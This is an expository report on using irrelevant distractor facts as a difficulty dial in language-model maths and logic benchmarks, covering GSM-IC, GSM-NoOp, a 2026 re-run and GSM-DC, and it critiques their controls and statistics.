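# Distractor Facts as a Difficulty Setting in Tests of Language-Model Reasoning

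## What a distractor fact is and how it can set difficulty

Researchers measure how well large language models reason with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. A model's accuracy is the share of problems it gets right. Researchers can make a problem harder without changing the problem itself by adding distractor facts, which are true but have no bearing on the answer. They can choose exactly how many to add, from none to hundreds, so the number of distractor facts can serve as a difficulty setting.

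Four terms from the field come up often. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, often a word or part of a word. For Claude, Anthropic's model family, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The context is all the text a model can refer to while it writes an answer, and Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the answer itself as part of it. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes on the way to its answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write such a chain, often a long one, before answering.

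Here is a problem with three facts and a question:

> The red shelf holds 4 books. The blue shelf holds 3 more books than the red shelf. The green shelf holds twice as many books as the blue shelf. How many books does the green shelf hold?

The blue shelf holds 4 + 3 = 7 books, so the green shelf holds 2 × 7 = 14. This is the base problem, the version before anyone adds anything. With three distractor facts it becomes:

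> The library opens at 9 o'clock. The red shelf holds 4 books. The white shelf holds 5 more books than the blue shelf. The blue shelf holds 3 more books than the red shelf. The green shelf holds twice as many books as the blue shelf. The red shelf is 90 centimetres wide. How many books does the green shelf hold?

And with nine:

> The library opens at 9 o'clock. The black shelf holds 8 books. The red shelf holds 4 books. The green shelf cost 40 euros. The white shelf holds 5 more books than the blue shelf. The grey shelf holds twice as many books as the black shelf. The blue shelf holds 3 more books than the red shelf. Three of the books on the red shelf are atlases. The green shelf holds twice as many books as the blue shelf. The white shelf stands next to the door. The red shelf is 90 centimetres wide. The librarian has worked there for 12 years. How many books does the green shelf hold?

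The answer is still 14, and the same two calculations still produce it.

### The definition

A distractor fact is true in the situation the problem describes, is consistent with every other stated fact, and can be deleted without changing the answer or the derivation. The derivation is the series of steps that leads to the answer, with no irrelevant steps included. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) calls this the minimal solution. A relevant fact is one the derivation needs. In this report, k is the number of relevant facts and m is the number of distractor facts.

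A distractor must leave the answer unchanged without making the problem easier. Suppose someone adds the sentence "The blue shelf holds 7 books." It is true and consistent with the rest of the problem, and the answer is still 14. But the solver can now double 7 and ignore the red shelf, which makes the problem easier, so the added sentence is not a distractor.

Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, use an exact criterion to rule out such sentences. They work with ontologies, which are formal catalogues of how concepts relate (every graduate is a student, every student enrols in some course). A *justification* for a conclusion is a subset of the given statements that is enough to prove the conclusion, but would not be if any statement were removed. The noise statements they add belong to no justification. In the shelf example, the three original facts form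 a justification, so k = 3. The shortcut sentence and the fact about the green shelf form a second justification, so the shortcut sentence cannot be used as noise.

Checking the answer after deleting one fact at a time would miss this. With the shortcut in place, the answer can still be derived after deleting either the shortcut or the fact that the red shelf has 4 books, but not after deleting both. *Redundancy in Logic I* (Liberatore, 2018) gives a set of four logical clauses with the same property.

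Whether a fact is irrelevant also depends on which proof steps may be used to solve the problem. *Propositional Independence* (2011) reviews a definition by Levy, Fikes and Sagiv, under which a formula is irrelevant to a query if it takes no part in deriving the query. Given A(1), C(2) and the rule that whatever is A is also B, one can derive B(1) without using C(2). If we replace the usual rule of inference with an unusual one that requires an extra premise for every conclusion, C(2) can serve as that premise and so becomes relevant, even though exactly the same conclusions follow. This hardly matters in school arithmetic, where everyone agrees on what counts as a step.

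Published tests often define distractors more loosely. *RECKONING* (2023) defines them as additional facts or rules "not directly relevant" to the question, and adds that a model should not be able to answer from the distractors alone. The fact about the red shelf, taken by itself, would meet that last condition. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) instructs a model to write long distracting documents that leave the correct answer exactly the same, but does not require the steps that lead to it to stay the same. The corresponding instructions in *SUPERNOVA* (2026) require the model to preserve both the answer and the core reasoning chain. *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (2024) counts information as relevant if it leads to a definite answer, even a wrong one, and sorts irrelevant information into three grades, from unrelated to related. Two benchmarks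 that report results "with distractors" can therefore have added quite different kinds of information.

### What is not a distractor fact

A false statement does not count as a distractor fact, whether or not it changes the answer. If the problem says the red shelf holds 6 books when it really holds 4, a solver who reasons perfectly gets 18 instead of 14. A false statement about something irrelevant, such as a wrong opening time, leaves the answer at 14, but a solver who notices the mistake has reason to doubt the rest of the text.

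A rival statement gives the queried item a different value: "The green shelf holds 11 books." The text now supports both 14 and 11, and the solver has to pick one or decline to answer. A contradiction can also affect an earlier step in the derivation. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) test distractors and contradiction in separate phases. In one phase they add inert rules to a chain of deductions, and the right answer remains "True". In another they also insert a statement that contradicts a middle link of the chain, and they score "Indeterminate" as correct.

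Deleting the fact that the red shelf has 4 books makes the base problem unanswerable. Yang, Chen and Sattler have a separate task for this, in which the model must judge whether the premises are sufficient. A misleading instruction ("add up every number in the text") is an order, not a fact that can be true or false, and it tests whether the model obeys.

A distractor fact is a true statement in the problem. It is most likely to be confused with the wrong options of a multiple-choice question, which are false answers that test designers also call distractors. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) uses the word for wrong options, and matches them to the right one in content, sentence structure and length. Wrong options can set difficulty too. *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025) produces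 easier and harder ones for fill-in-the-blank questions.

### Reasoning depth and checking cost

Reasoning depth is the number of steps needed to get from the relevant facts to the answer, where each step after the first uses the result of an earlier one. The shelf problem has depth 2. Depth can differ from k, as in a question that gives the number of items on each of five shelves and asks for the total, which has five relevant facts but needs only one addition. Adding distractor facts changes neither k nor depth, which is much of their appeal as a difficulty setting.

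Distractor facts add to the solver's work, because the solver must establish that they don't matter. The library's opening time takes close to no work to rule out. The sentence about the white shelf takes more, because it is about books, mentions the blue shelf and yields a number (12). It is useless only because no step leads from the white shelf to the green one. Test designers can deliberately make distractors harder to rule out. *QMFOL* (2026) builds some of its distractor rules by taking a real rule and replacing one of its properties with a new one, so that the result looks much like a rule the solver needs. The generator in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) has separate settings for the depth of the problem, the number of irrelevant people and the number of irrelevant sentences. The irrelevant people come with their own whole chains of reasoning, shuffled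 in among the real ones.

In the shelf example, a solver could avoid the extra work from distractors altogether, at least in principle, because a valid derivation from true and consistent facts is correct whatever else the text contains. Someone who works backward from the question (green needs blue, blue needs red) can stop at 14 without proving that the white shelf is irrelevant, whereas someone who works forward and computes everything computable has to work through every shelf.

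Distractors are harder to rule out in puzzles whose facts change over time. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses statements that update people's attributes in strict order, such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music." This statement affects the person in the question only if that person is wearing green socks at that point, and the solver may have to work through many of the earlier statements to find out. The solver has to check even if the statement turns out to be irrelevant.

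### Why the share cannot change alone

Let n be the total number of stated facts. If a test contains no shortcuts or contradictions, every stated fact is either relevant or a distractor, so

n = k + m.

The distractor share is m/n, or m/(k + m), and the relevant share is k/n. The three versions of the shelf problem have distractor shares of 0%, 50% and 75%.

The identity looks too trivial to matter, but it limits every experiment that uses the share as a dial. If k and n both stay constant, then m = n − k stays constant, and so does the share. To raise the share, an evaluator has to add text or remove relevant facts. Writing s for the distractor share, n = k/(1 − s) when k is constant and k = n(1 − s) when n is constant:

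| Distractor share | Total facts n, if k stays at 3 | Relevant facts k, if n stays at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 60 |
| 50% | 6 | 30 |
| 75% | 12 | 15 |
| 90% | 30 | 6 |
| 95% | 60 | 3 |

If k is held constant, the text grows twentyfold from the top row to the bottom, so a fall in accuracy could come from the added length. Holding n constant keeps the length the same but reduces the number of relevant facts. Fewer relevant facts usually mean fewer steps, so the problem gets easier as the noise gets worse, and the two effects can offset each other.

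Islam and colleagues keep k constant. Their distractor phase uses a chain of four rules and one starting fact, and the number of distractor rules doubles repeatedly from 1 to 128. This raises the distractors' share of the statements from 17% to 96% and the total from 6 to 133. Kaiser and colleagues keep n constant, at 20, 50, 100 or 250 statements, and vary the percentage that concern the person in the question. At 100 statements, lowering that percentage from 95 to 5 removes 90 of the 95 statements about that person. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, add m distractor quantities to a graph of quantities without changing the solution path. Because they also cap the size of the graph, the identity applies here too, and a longer path leaves less room for distractors.

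An evaluator can hold the token count steady by padding the shorter versions with neutral filler, text that resembles nothing in the problem. But the amount of filler then falls as distractors are added, so the distractor share is still not the only thing that changes. A matched control is a comparison version that differs from the test version only in the property under study. No perfect matched control exists for the distractor share, so an evaluator has to decide which imperfect one answers the question at hand.

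### Why evaluators want the dial

Distractor facts are attractive partly for practical reasons. A program can generate unlimited problems, and because it builds each one around a solution, the evaluator knows the answer before testing any model. Adding distractor facts does not change that answer, whereas lengthening the derivation creates a different problem. Other researchers can also reproduce the number of distractors. The *SUPERNOVA* instructions instead define difficulty by its intended effect. They call for a distractor that would make a mid-tier model fail while a strong one still succeeds, a target that will change as models improve.

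The other reason for adding distractors is realism. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems. They point out that exam questions tend to contain only what the solution requires, while real problems come with related information that may or may not matter. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a context window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a full context holds about 2,500 pages. For most single questions about a file that long, nearly every sentence is irrelevant.

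Suppose a model solves the base problem but fails the version with nine distractor facts. It may have been distracted in the ordinary sense, meaning that it used an irrelevant fact in its derivation, such as by adding the white shelf's books to the total. But it also had four times as many facts to process. Imagine a solver that never uses a distractor in its derivation but has a 1% chance of ruining its answer with each fact it handles. It solves 0.99³, or 97%, of problems with 3 facts, 89% of those with 12, and 37% of those with 100. Although this solver is never distracted, its accuracy drop, meaning accuracy on the base problem minus accuracy on the altered one, is 8 percentage points at 12 facts.

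Any experiment that varies m has to show whether accuracy fell because irrelevant facts misled the model or because the model had more to do. Both explanations predict that accuracy falls as m rises, so separating them takes matched controls and some statistics. The work of checking facts is hard to assign to either explanation. Ruling out a near-copy of a relevant fact is extra work, but it is needed only because the fact is tempting.

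## One irrelevant sentence in a school maths problem

The smallest change to the difficulty setting is adding one distractor fact to a problem that had none. This barely lengthens the text, so the extra reading alone should lower a solver's accuracy very little. The imaginary solver with a 1% chance of error per fact would lose only about one percentage point. Two well-known experiments that added a single statement found much larger drops, and researchers still disagree about what caused the larger drop.

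Both experiments start from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems with worked solutions. Solving them requires only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

### GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues called their 2023 test GSM-IC, short for Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context. They drew 1,000 problems at random from GSM8K's training set, then picked 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. These base problems take two to seven steps, and 60 take two. In one, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that require 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The problem is to find how many more tickets she should buy, and the answer is 8.

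Just before the question they inserted one sentence, made from a template with blanks for a person and a number. They varied three of its properties:

- **Topic.** An on-topic sentence for Jeanne's problem is about someone who rides some number of kilometres to the bus station. An off-topic one gives someone's shoe size.
- **Names.** The person is either connected to a character in the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") or a stranger such as Ada or Jack.
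- **Size of the number.** A number counts as in range if it lies between a tenth and ten times some number in the problem or its solution.

Combining these properties gave 58,052 altered problems. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not change the standard solution. Some of the altered problems are still odd. In one printed example, the neighbour rides 8 kilometres, which is also the number of tickets Jeanne needs, so a model that copied the irrelevant number would have been marked correct. In another, the added sentence about a girl's father implies that he was 14 when she was born.

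The study tested two OpenAI models of the time, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on a random sample of 4,000 altered problems and compared four ways of prompting them. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model one worked example with its intermediate steps. The zero-shot version gives no example and tells the model to think step by step. In least-to-most prompting, the worked example first splits the problem into smaller questions. Program prompting has the model write a short Python program, which an interpreter then runs.

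Shi and colleagues reported accuracy in two ways. Micro accuracy is the share of altered problems that the model gets right. Macro accuracy is the share of base problems for which it gets every altered version right. They also divided each figure by the accuracy on the base problems, to allow for methods that were weaker to begin with. The results for code-davinci-002, in per cent except for the drop, were:

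| Prompting method | Base problems | One sentence added (micro) | Accuracy drop (points) | Added sentence, plus instruction to ignore | Every version right (macro, no instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 22.6 | 77.8 | 6.0 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 16.5 | 80.6 | 18.0 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 56.7 | 5.0 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 44.0 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 30.5 | 1.0 |

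The macro figures are very low, but they depend heavily on how many versions of each problem the test includes. The sample has about 40 versions per base problem. A method that got each version right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 40 right for only 13% of the base problems. Micro accuracy doesn't depend on the number of versions in this way, so it is the better figure to compare with other tests.

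The base column also needs some caution, because the 100 problems were ones that some method had already solved. On a broader GSM8K sample, the same chain-of-thought prompt reached only 60%. Some of those solutions were probably lucky, so any change of wording, however harmless, would turn a few right answers into wrong ones, and these would count toward the drop.

Comparing two kinds of added sentence avoids this problem, because both change the original text. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 got 80.7% right after an off-topic sentence and 63.1% after an on-topic one. The gap was 12.6 points for least-to-most prompting and 19.4 for program prompting. Connecting the person in the added sentence to a character in the problem lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 points, and using an in-range number lowered it by 0 to 4. All the added sentences were short, so length can't explain much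 of the gap between off-topic and on-topic sentences. I would put more weight on that gap than on the overall drop in accuracy.

The wrong answers show two sorts of failure. In one problem, Maria uses an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the model must work out how much she will spend on soap in a year ($48). The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model used the neighbour's 10 months in Maria's calculation and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it never used the 10, but it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. The first error is ordinary distraction, but the second is harder to classify because the irrelevant sentence changed the answer without entering the calculation.

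Shi and colleagues then told the model in advance to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." This recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost with chain-of-thought prompting, and 2.3 of the 28.6 lost with program prompting. A plain instruction to solve school maths problems made no significant difference, so the gain came from the permission to ignore information. The permission changed accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems by 1.5 points or less. Putting an irrelevant sentence into the worked example also raised chain-of-thought accuracy, from 72.4% to 76.8%.

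Sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one helped far more, raising chain-of-thought accuracy on the altered problems to 88.1%, compared with 96.0% on the base problems with the same voting. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the added sentence mostly made the model less likely to reach the right answer rather than unable to reach it.

Shi and colleagues cite three psychology studies, published between 1979 and 2002, as evidence that irrelevant information can also significantly lower problem-solving accuracy in some children and even in adults. They did not give the GSM-IC problems to people, so there is no human drop to compare with the model's 22.6 points.

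### GSM-NoOp

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, made the added statement much more tempting. They first turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates, replacing names and numbers with variables and setting ranges and conditions so that, for example, a division would come out whole. They then generated 50 versions of each template to make the 5,000 questions of GSM-Symbolic. They also made harder sets by adding one or two clauses that do affect the answer.

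GSM-NoOp (from "no operation") adds a statement to the templates that seems to matter but does not. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has, and the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

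The study covered 25 models, each of which saw eight worked examples before the question. These are some of the results, in per cent except for the drop:

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant statement added | Drop from the irrelevant statement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
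| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2b | 8.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

GSM-Symbolic is the right baseline here, because GSM-NoOp uses its templates. The drop of "up to 65%" in the abstract is evidently measured from the original GSM8K questions, on which Phi-3-mini scored higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues also remark that recent models declined more than older ones. This is partly because a model that starts at 8% can drop by at most 8 percentage points. Among the strongest models in the table, the drop gets smaller again.

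The column for relevant clauses is a rough control for added work. GPT-4o's score fell 6.9 points with two extra clauses that it needed to use, but 31.8 points with one that it should have ignored. More text and more steps can't explain a difference that large.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally. On this view, a model subtracts after a phrase like "five of them were smaller" because such phrases led to subtraction in many problems it has seen. The researchers report that models also often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

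The researchers tried to fix the failure by giving the models better worked examples. In one trial, all eight examples were versions of the question being tested, without the irrelevant statement. In another, the examples came from other GSM-NoOp questions, and their solutions showed the irrelevant statement being ignored. Neither set of examples helped Llama-3-8B or Phi-3 much, though some weaker models did considerably better with examples of the same question. The researchers took the failures as a sign of a deeper problem with the models' reasoning.

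Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) pointed out that a good pattern matcher given eight solutions to the same question should copy the pattern. If models failed to do so, they may also have been struggling to match patterns.

### Changed numbers and added statements

GSM-Symbolic also reported a second finding, which people often confuse with the one about irrelevant statements but which has held up much less well. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the original 100 questions, even though only names and numbers had changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as further evidence that the models do not genuinely reason.

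When Ivanova and colleagues tested the 25 models one at a time, only three did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original questions, and one did significantly better. They also noticed that the new numbers could be larger. In the template printed in the paper, one quantity was 62 in the original question, but its new values range from 100 to 500. Models make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers, even when they have set up the calculation correctly.

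Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the models, all with openly available weights. Because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, they used a mixed-effects regression, which gave each template its own baseline difficulty. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change between the original questions and the new versions. The numbers in GSM-Symbolic were larger than those in the original questions, and once the regression allowed for that, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

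Długosz and colleagues explicitly left the added irrelevant clauses out of their study, so their result is no reason to doubt the drop in accuracy on GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues tested that drop and found it significant for every model.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops from changed names and numbers are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues. They reject those assumptions, which treat each answer as a weighted coin toss, because they think someone who has truly understood a question should get every version of it right. GPT-4o's 31.8-point drop from an added irrelevant sentence is far too large for the choice of test to matter.

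### Whether the added statement is really irrelevant

Statistical significance shows that accuracy fell, but not why. One explanation is that the models read the problem correctly and made a reasonable guess about what the question meant. Writers of word problems seldom include details for no reason, so a reader told that five kiwis were small may suppose that the small ones are not meant to count. Under that interpretation, 185 is the correct answer.

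The kiwi problem is a fairly weak case for this explanation, because the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and small ones still count. Two other examples in the paper support it better. In one, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". In the other, someone buys 10 loaves and 10 muffins, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both put the irrelevant fact inside the question, as a condition on the answer, whereas GSM-IC put its sentence before the question. The literal answers are still clear ($291 and $60), but "assuming" and "if" normally introduce something the solver is supposed to use.

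A statement can therefore meet the definition of a distractor fact and still leave a careful reader unsure what the question means. Researchers re-ran the test in March 2026 to find out how much of the GSM-NoOp drop comes from such cases. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so they had to make their own. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write one irrelevant but plausible numerical statement for each, with the three published examples as a guide. They discarded malformed ones, leaving 945.

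OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then labelled each statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It judged only 117 of the 945, or 12.4%, to be truly irrelevant. These are paraphrases of some that it kept and some that it rejected as ambiguous:

| Kept as truly irrelevant | Rejected as ambiguous |
|---|---|
| A shop gives 15% off orders of at least 50 anchors (the order is smaller) | A review found that three of Qasim's three-point baskets were worth only two |
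| Luis took three days of unpaid leave in February (the question is about a later total) | The items cost €12 each in last month's sale |
| Four of the boys have sisters among the girls | The same bags held 8 kg each last season |

The replicators tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set of 945 questions, the drop was almost the same as in the original paper. On the 117 audited questions, it was between 0 and 2 points, and they could not distinguish it from zero for any model. They concluded that the models had mostly been reasonable to treat the added information as possibly relevant.

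GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because the replicators used the August 2024 version, which was current when the original paper came out. It showed the drop on the full set but not on the audited one, so progress between 2024 and 2026 can't be the explanation, whereas newer models might have handled the distractors simply by being better.

The rejected statements also vary a great deal. The one about Qasim's baskets is relevant on any natural reading, because his total changes if three baskets were worth two points instead of three. A model that takes this into account is marked wrong for a correct answer. The sale price, however, is explicitly last month's, so a careful reader has no reason to use it for a purchase today. A model that uses it has arguably been distracted, but the audit removes that failure along with the faulty question about Qasim.

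The main weakness of the re-run is that the auditor was itself a language model, and it may have labelled statements ambiguous when they were the sort that mislead language models. The filter would then keep the easy distractors, and other models would do well on them even if the rejected ones were clear. The labels also look somewhat inconsistent. Luis's leave in February and last month's sale price are both facts about an earlier period, but GPT-5.5 kept the first and rejected the second. One difference is that the sale price gives a second value for something the solver needs, which makes it both more ambiguous and more likely to mislead.

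Claude Opus 4.6 audited the same statements and kept 36% of them, three times as many. Cohen's kappa for the two auditors was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is poor, though much of the disagreement may come from their different strictness. If the figure refers to the choice between keeping and rejecting, two auditors who keep 12% and 36% can't score above about 0.4, even if the second keeps everything the first does. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus kept.

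The audited set has only 117 questions. At an accuracy of 95%, that gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because several questions can come from one template. The audit could easily miss a true drop of 4 or 5 points, but not the drop of roughly 30 points that the original paper suggests for GPT-4o.

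It is less clear how far the finding applies to Apple's own questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe several checks on their templates, but no separate check that readers would agree the added statements were irrelevant. A similar overall drop suggests the two sets resemble each other, but doesn't show that they contain the same proportion of unclear questions. Giving both kinds of question to people would help, but neither the original researchers nor the replicators report doing this.

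Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for the older results. Few people would think that a neighbour's shampoo affects what Maria spends on soap, and in GSM-IC, explicitly telling models they could ignore irrelevant information recovered only a quarter of the loss with chain-of-thought prompting. Among the 2024 models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 were given eight solved problems in which the extra statement was correctly ignored. These should have made clear what the questioner wanted, but both models still used the statement. For GPT-4o, by contrast, unclear questions probably account for most of the drop.

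## Adding distractors one by one to a graph of quantities

People could argue about whether the statements in GSM-NoOp were irrelevant, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the 2026 re-run of that test, relied on language models to judge them. Having a program write the whole problem avoids this dispute, because the program fixes what the answer depends on before it writes a sentence. The problems in GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context) are generated this way. Yang and colleagues built it for their 2025 study of irrelevant context so that they could set the number of distractor facts and the reasoning depth separately.

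### From graph to word problem

The program starts with a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is a quantity, such as the number of books on a shelf. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the first is used to calculate the second. The program picks a quantity to ask about and creates a solution path, which lists everything needed to calculate that quantity, with each item after the ones it depends on.

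The program then adds m quantities that are not on the path. Some are plain numbers, and others depend on quantities already in the graph, including ones on the path. The new arrows run only towards the added quantities, so nothing on the path depends on a distractor.

Here is the example from the paper, with bookshelves in place of its supermarkets:

| Quantity | How to get it | Role |
|---|---|---|
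| Red | 3 | On the path |
| Blue | red + 1 | On the path |
| Green | 4 × blue | On the path (the question) |
| White | red + blue + green | Distractor |
| Grey | 4 | Distractor |

The program turns each row into a sentence from a template and mixes the distractors in with the rest:

> The red shelf holds 3 books. The grey shelf holds 4 books. The blue shelf holds 1 more book than the red shelf. The white shelf holds as many books as the red, blue and green shelves together. The green shelf holds 4 times as many books as the blue shelf. How many books does the green shelf hold?

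The blue shelf holds 4 books, so the green one holds 16. GSM-DC does all its arithmetic modulo 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 5, so the expected answer is 1. Yang and colleagues chose this to stop models from failing on large numbers.

Exactly one sentence defines each quantity, which rules out the shortcuts and contradictions described earlier, since either would need a second statement about the same quantity. But some GSM-DC questions ask for the total number of animals in an enclosure, and under the prompt's rules, anything the text doesn't mention doesn't exist. A distractor that put newts in that enclosure would change the answer, so the program has to keep such quantities out.

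### Two earlier generators

GSM-DC takes its sentence templates and its system of nested categories from iGSM, which Ye, Xu and colleagues built for *Physics of Language Models* (2024). In iGSM, an experimenter can set the length of the solution but, according to Yang and colleagues, has no explicit control over the distractors. Its solutions also run only from parts to totals. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also known as GSM-Infinite, added a reverse mode in which the problem gives the total and the solver has to find a part.

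GSM-Infinite lets an evaluator set the number of arithmetic operations and the length of the text. It fills the text to the chosen length with extra quantities, connected by arrows that point from the real quantities to the extra ones, much as in GSM-DC. An evaluator can therefore make a problem longer without making its solution longer, but the amount of noise and the length of the text always rise together.

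Zhou and colleagues scored each model by adding up its accuracy, in per cent, over increasing numbers of operations until it fell below 5%. A model that solved everything up to 20 operations and nothing after that would score about 2,000. These are the averages over three kinds of problem:

| Model | No noise | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 |
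| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,542 | 479 | 395 | 356 |

Most of the loss comes with the first 8,000 tokens. Of the ten models tested at every length, DeepSeek-V3 had the best noise-free score but ranked seventh at 32,000 tokens. A ranking on clean problems is evidently a poor guide to performance on noisy ones, though the table doesn't separate the effect of the extra length from that of the extra quantities.

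In a side experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the length at 8,000 tokens and changed the kind of noise. They compared Llama-3.1-70B, given the full text, with a retrieval system that first picked out the passages most similar to the question. With neutral filler such as "The sky is blue", the retrieval system did better than the model on its own because it could discard the filler. With GSM-Infinite's own noise, it couldn't separate the needed sentences from the rest. Extra quantities built from the graph are therefore hard to rule out by wording alone.

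### Three ways to score a solution

A GSM-DC solution has to follow a fixed format, defining one quantity at a time, so that a parser can check it. The parser gives three all-or-nothing scores:

- **Step accuracy** requires every calculation to be correct and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined.
- **Path accuracy** requires the right quantities to go into the solution, whether or not the arithmetic is correct.
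- **Answer accuracy** requires only that the final number be right.

In one printed example, GPT-4o-mini chose every quantity correctly but calculated 3 − 4 modulo 5 as 0 instead of 4. Its path was right, but it failed on steps and on the answer. The problem contained no distractor sentences, so unfamiliar arithmetic can lower the step score without any distraction.

A model can also make a mistake and still reach the correct answer. In another printed solution, the model subtracts the wrong quantity in one step, but the final answer is correct because the wrong quantity and the right one both equal 2. Such accidents are common when there are only five possible values, and even a model that guesses at random will get a fifth of the answers right on average.

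The definition of path accuracy has also changed. The first version of the paper allowed no extraneous quantities in the solution. In the September 2025 version, Yang and colleagues allow extra steps as long as no irrelevant quantity enters a calculation on the path. A solver who needlessly calculates the white shelf but still gets the green one right fails under the first rule and passes under the second. This matters for a test of distraction because a solver who calculates everything has more chances to break the first rule as m grows, even if no distractor misleads it. The reported results are the same in both versions, so it is unclear which rule produced them.

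### How accuracy fell as distractors were added

Yang and colleagues tested six non-reasoning models: Grok-3-Beta, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and three Llama models with 70, 8 and 1 billion parameters. The problems had depths of 2 to 5 and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. Every prompt included five worked examples and a "Background" section listing which quantities could depend on which. This section was meant to help, though in the printed example it also lists connections for a bird park that isn't in the problem.

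Accuracy declined for all six models on all three measures. At depth 5, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. With 100 problems per condition, the margin of error on these drops is roughly 12 points for Grok-3-Beta and 9 for GPT-4.1, so both declines are real, but the estimates of their size are imprecise. Both models lost 24 percentage points. Yang and colleagues call GPT-4.1's decline steeper, which is true in relative terms, since it kept only 8% of its starting accuracy and Grok-3-Beta kept 44%.

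The experiment has no results for m = 0 (no distractors), so the drop in accuracy from that baseline is unknown for these models. Grok-3-Beta failed on 57% of the depth-5 problems with one distractor, but it might have failed on nearly as many with none.

Answer accuracy stayed much higher than step accuracy. In the published plots, Grok-3-Beta's answer accuracy stays above 50%. If 19% of its solutions were sound and the rest were random guesses, it would have answered only about 35% of the questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's step accuracy stays below 20%, but its answer accuracy reaches about 80% in its best condition. Yang and colleagues attribute the high answer scores to the strict solution format, which the models learned from the worked examples. But many right answers must have come from solutions that the parser rejected. Some of those solutions probably had errors that didn't affect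 the answer, and others may just have contained unneeded steps. The fall in step accuracy from 43% to 19% therefore overstates how often distractors led Grok-3-Beta to a wrong answer.

### The claimed power law

Yang and colleagues report that the error rate E grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors:

E ∝ m^δ

The exponent δ measures how fast errors accumulate. For Grok-3-Beta, the paper reports δ ≈ 0.11 at depth 2 and δ ≈ 0.49 at depth 5, and concludes that distractors hurt performance more in deeper problems.

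The depth-5 exponent doesn't match the step accuracies. An accuracy that falls from 43% to 19% means an error rate that rises from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.42, while m rises by a factor of 15. The exponent between those two points is

δ = ln(81/57) / ln(15) ≈ 0.13.

With an exponent of 0.49, the error rate would multiply by 15^0.49, or about 3.8. Starting from 57%, it would pass 100% at the fourth distractor and reach 215% at the fifteenth. Fitting the curve to all the points in between wouldn't close a gap this large.

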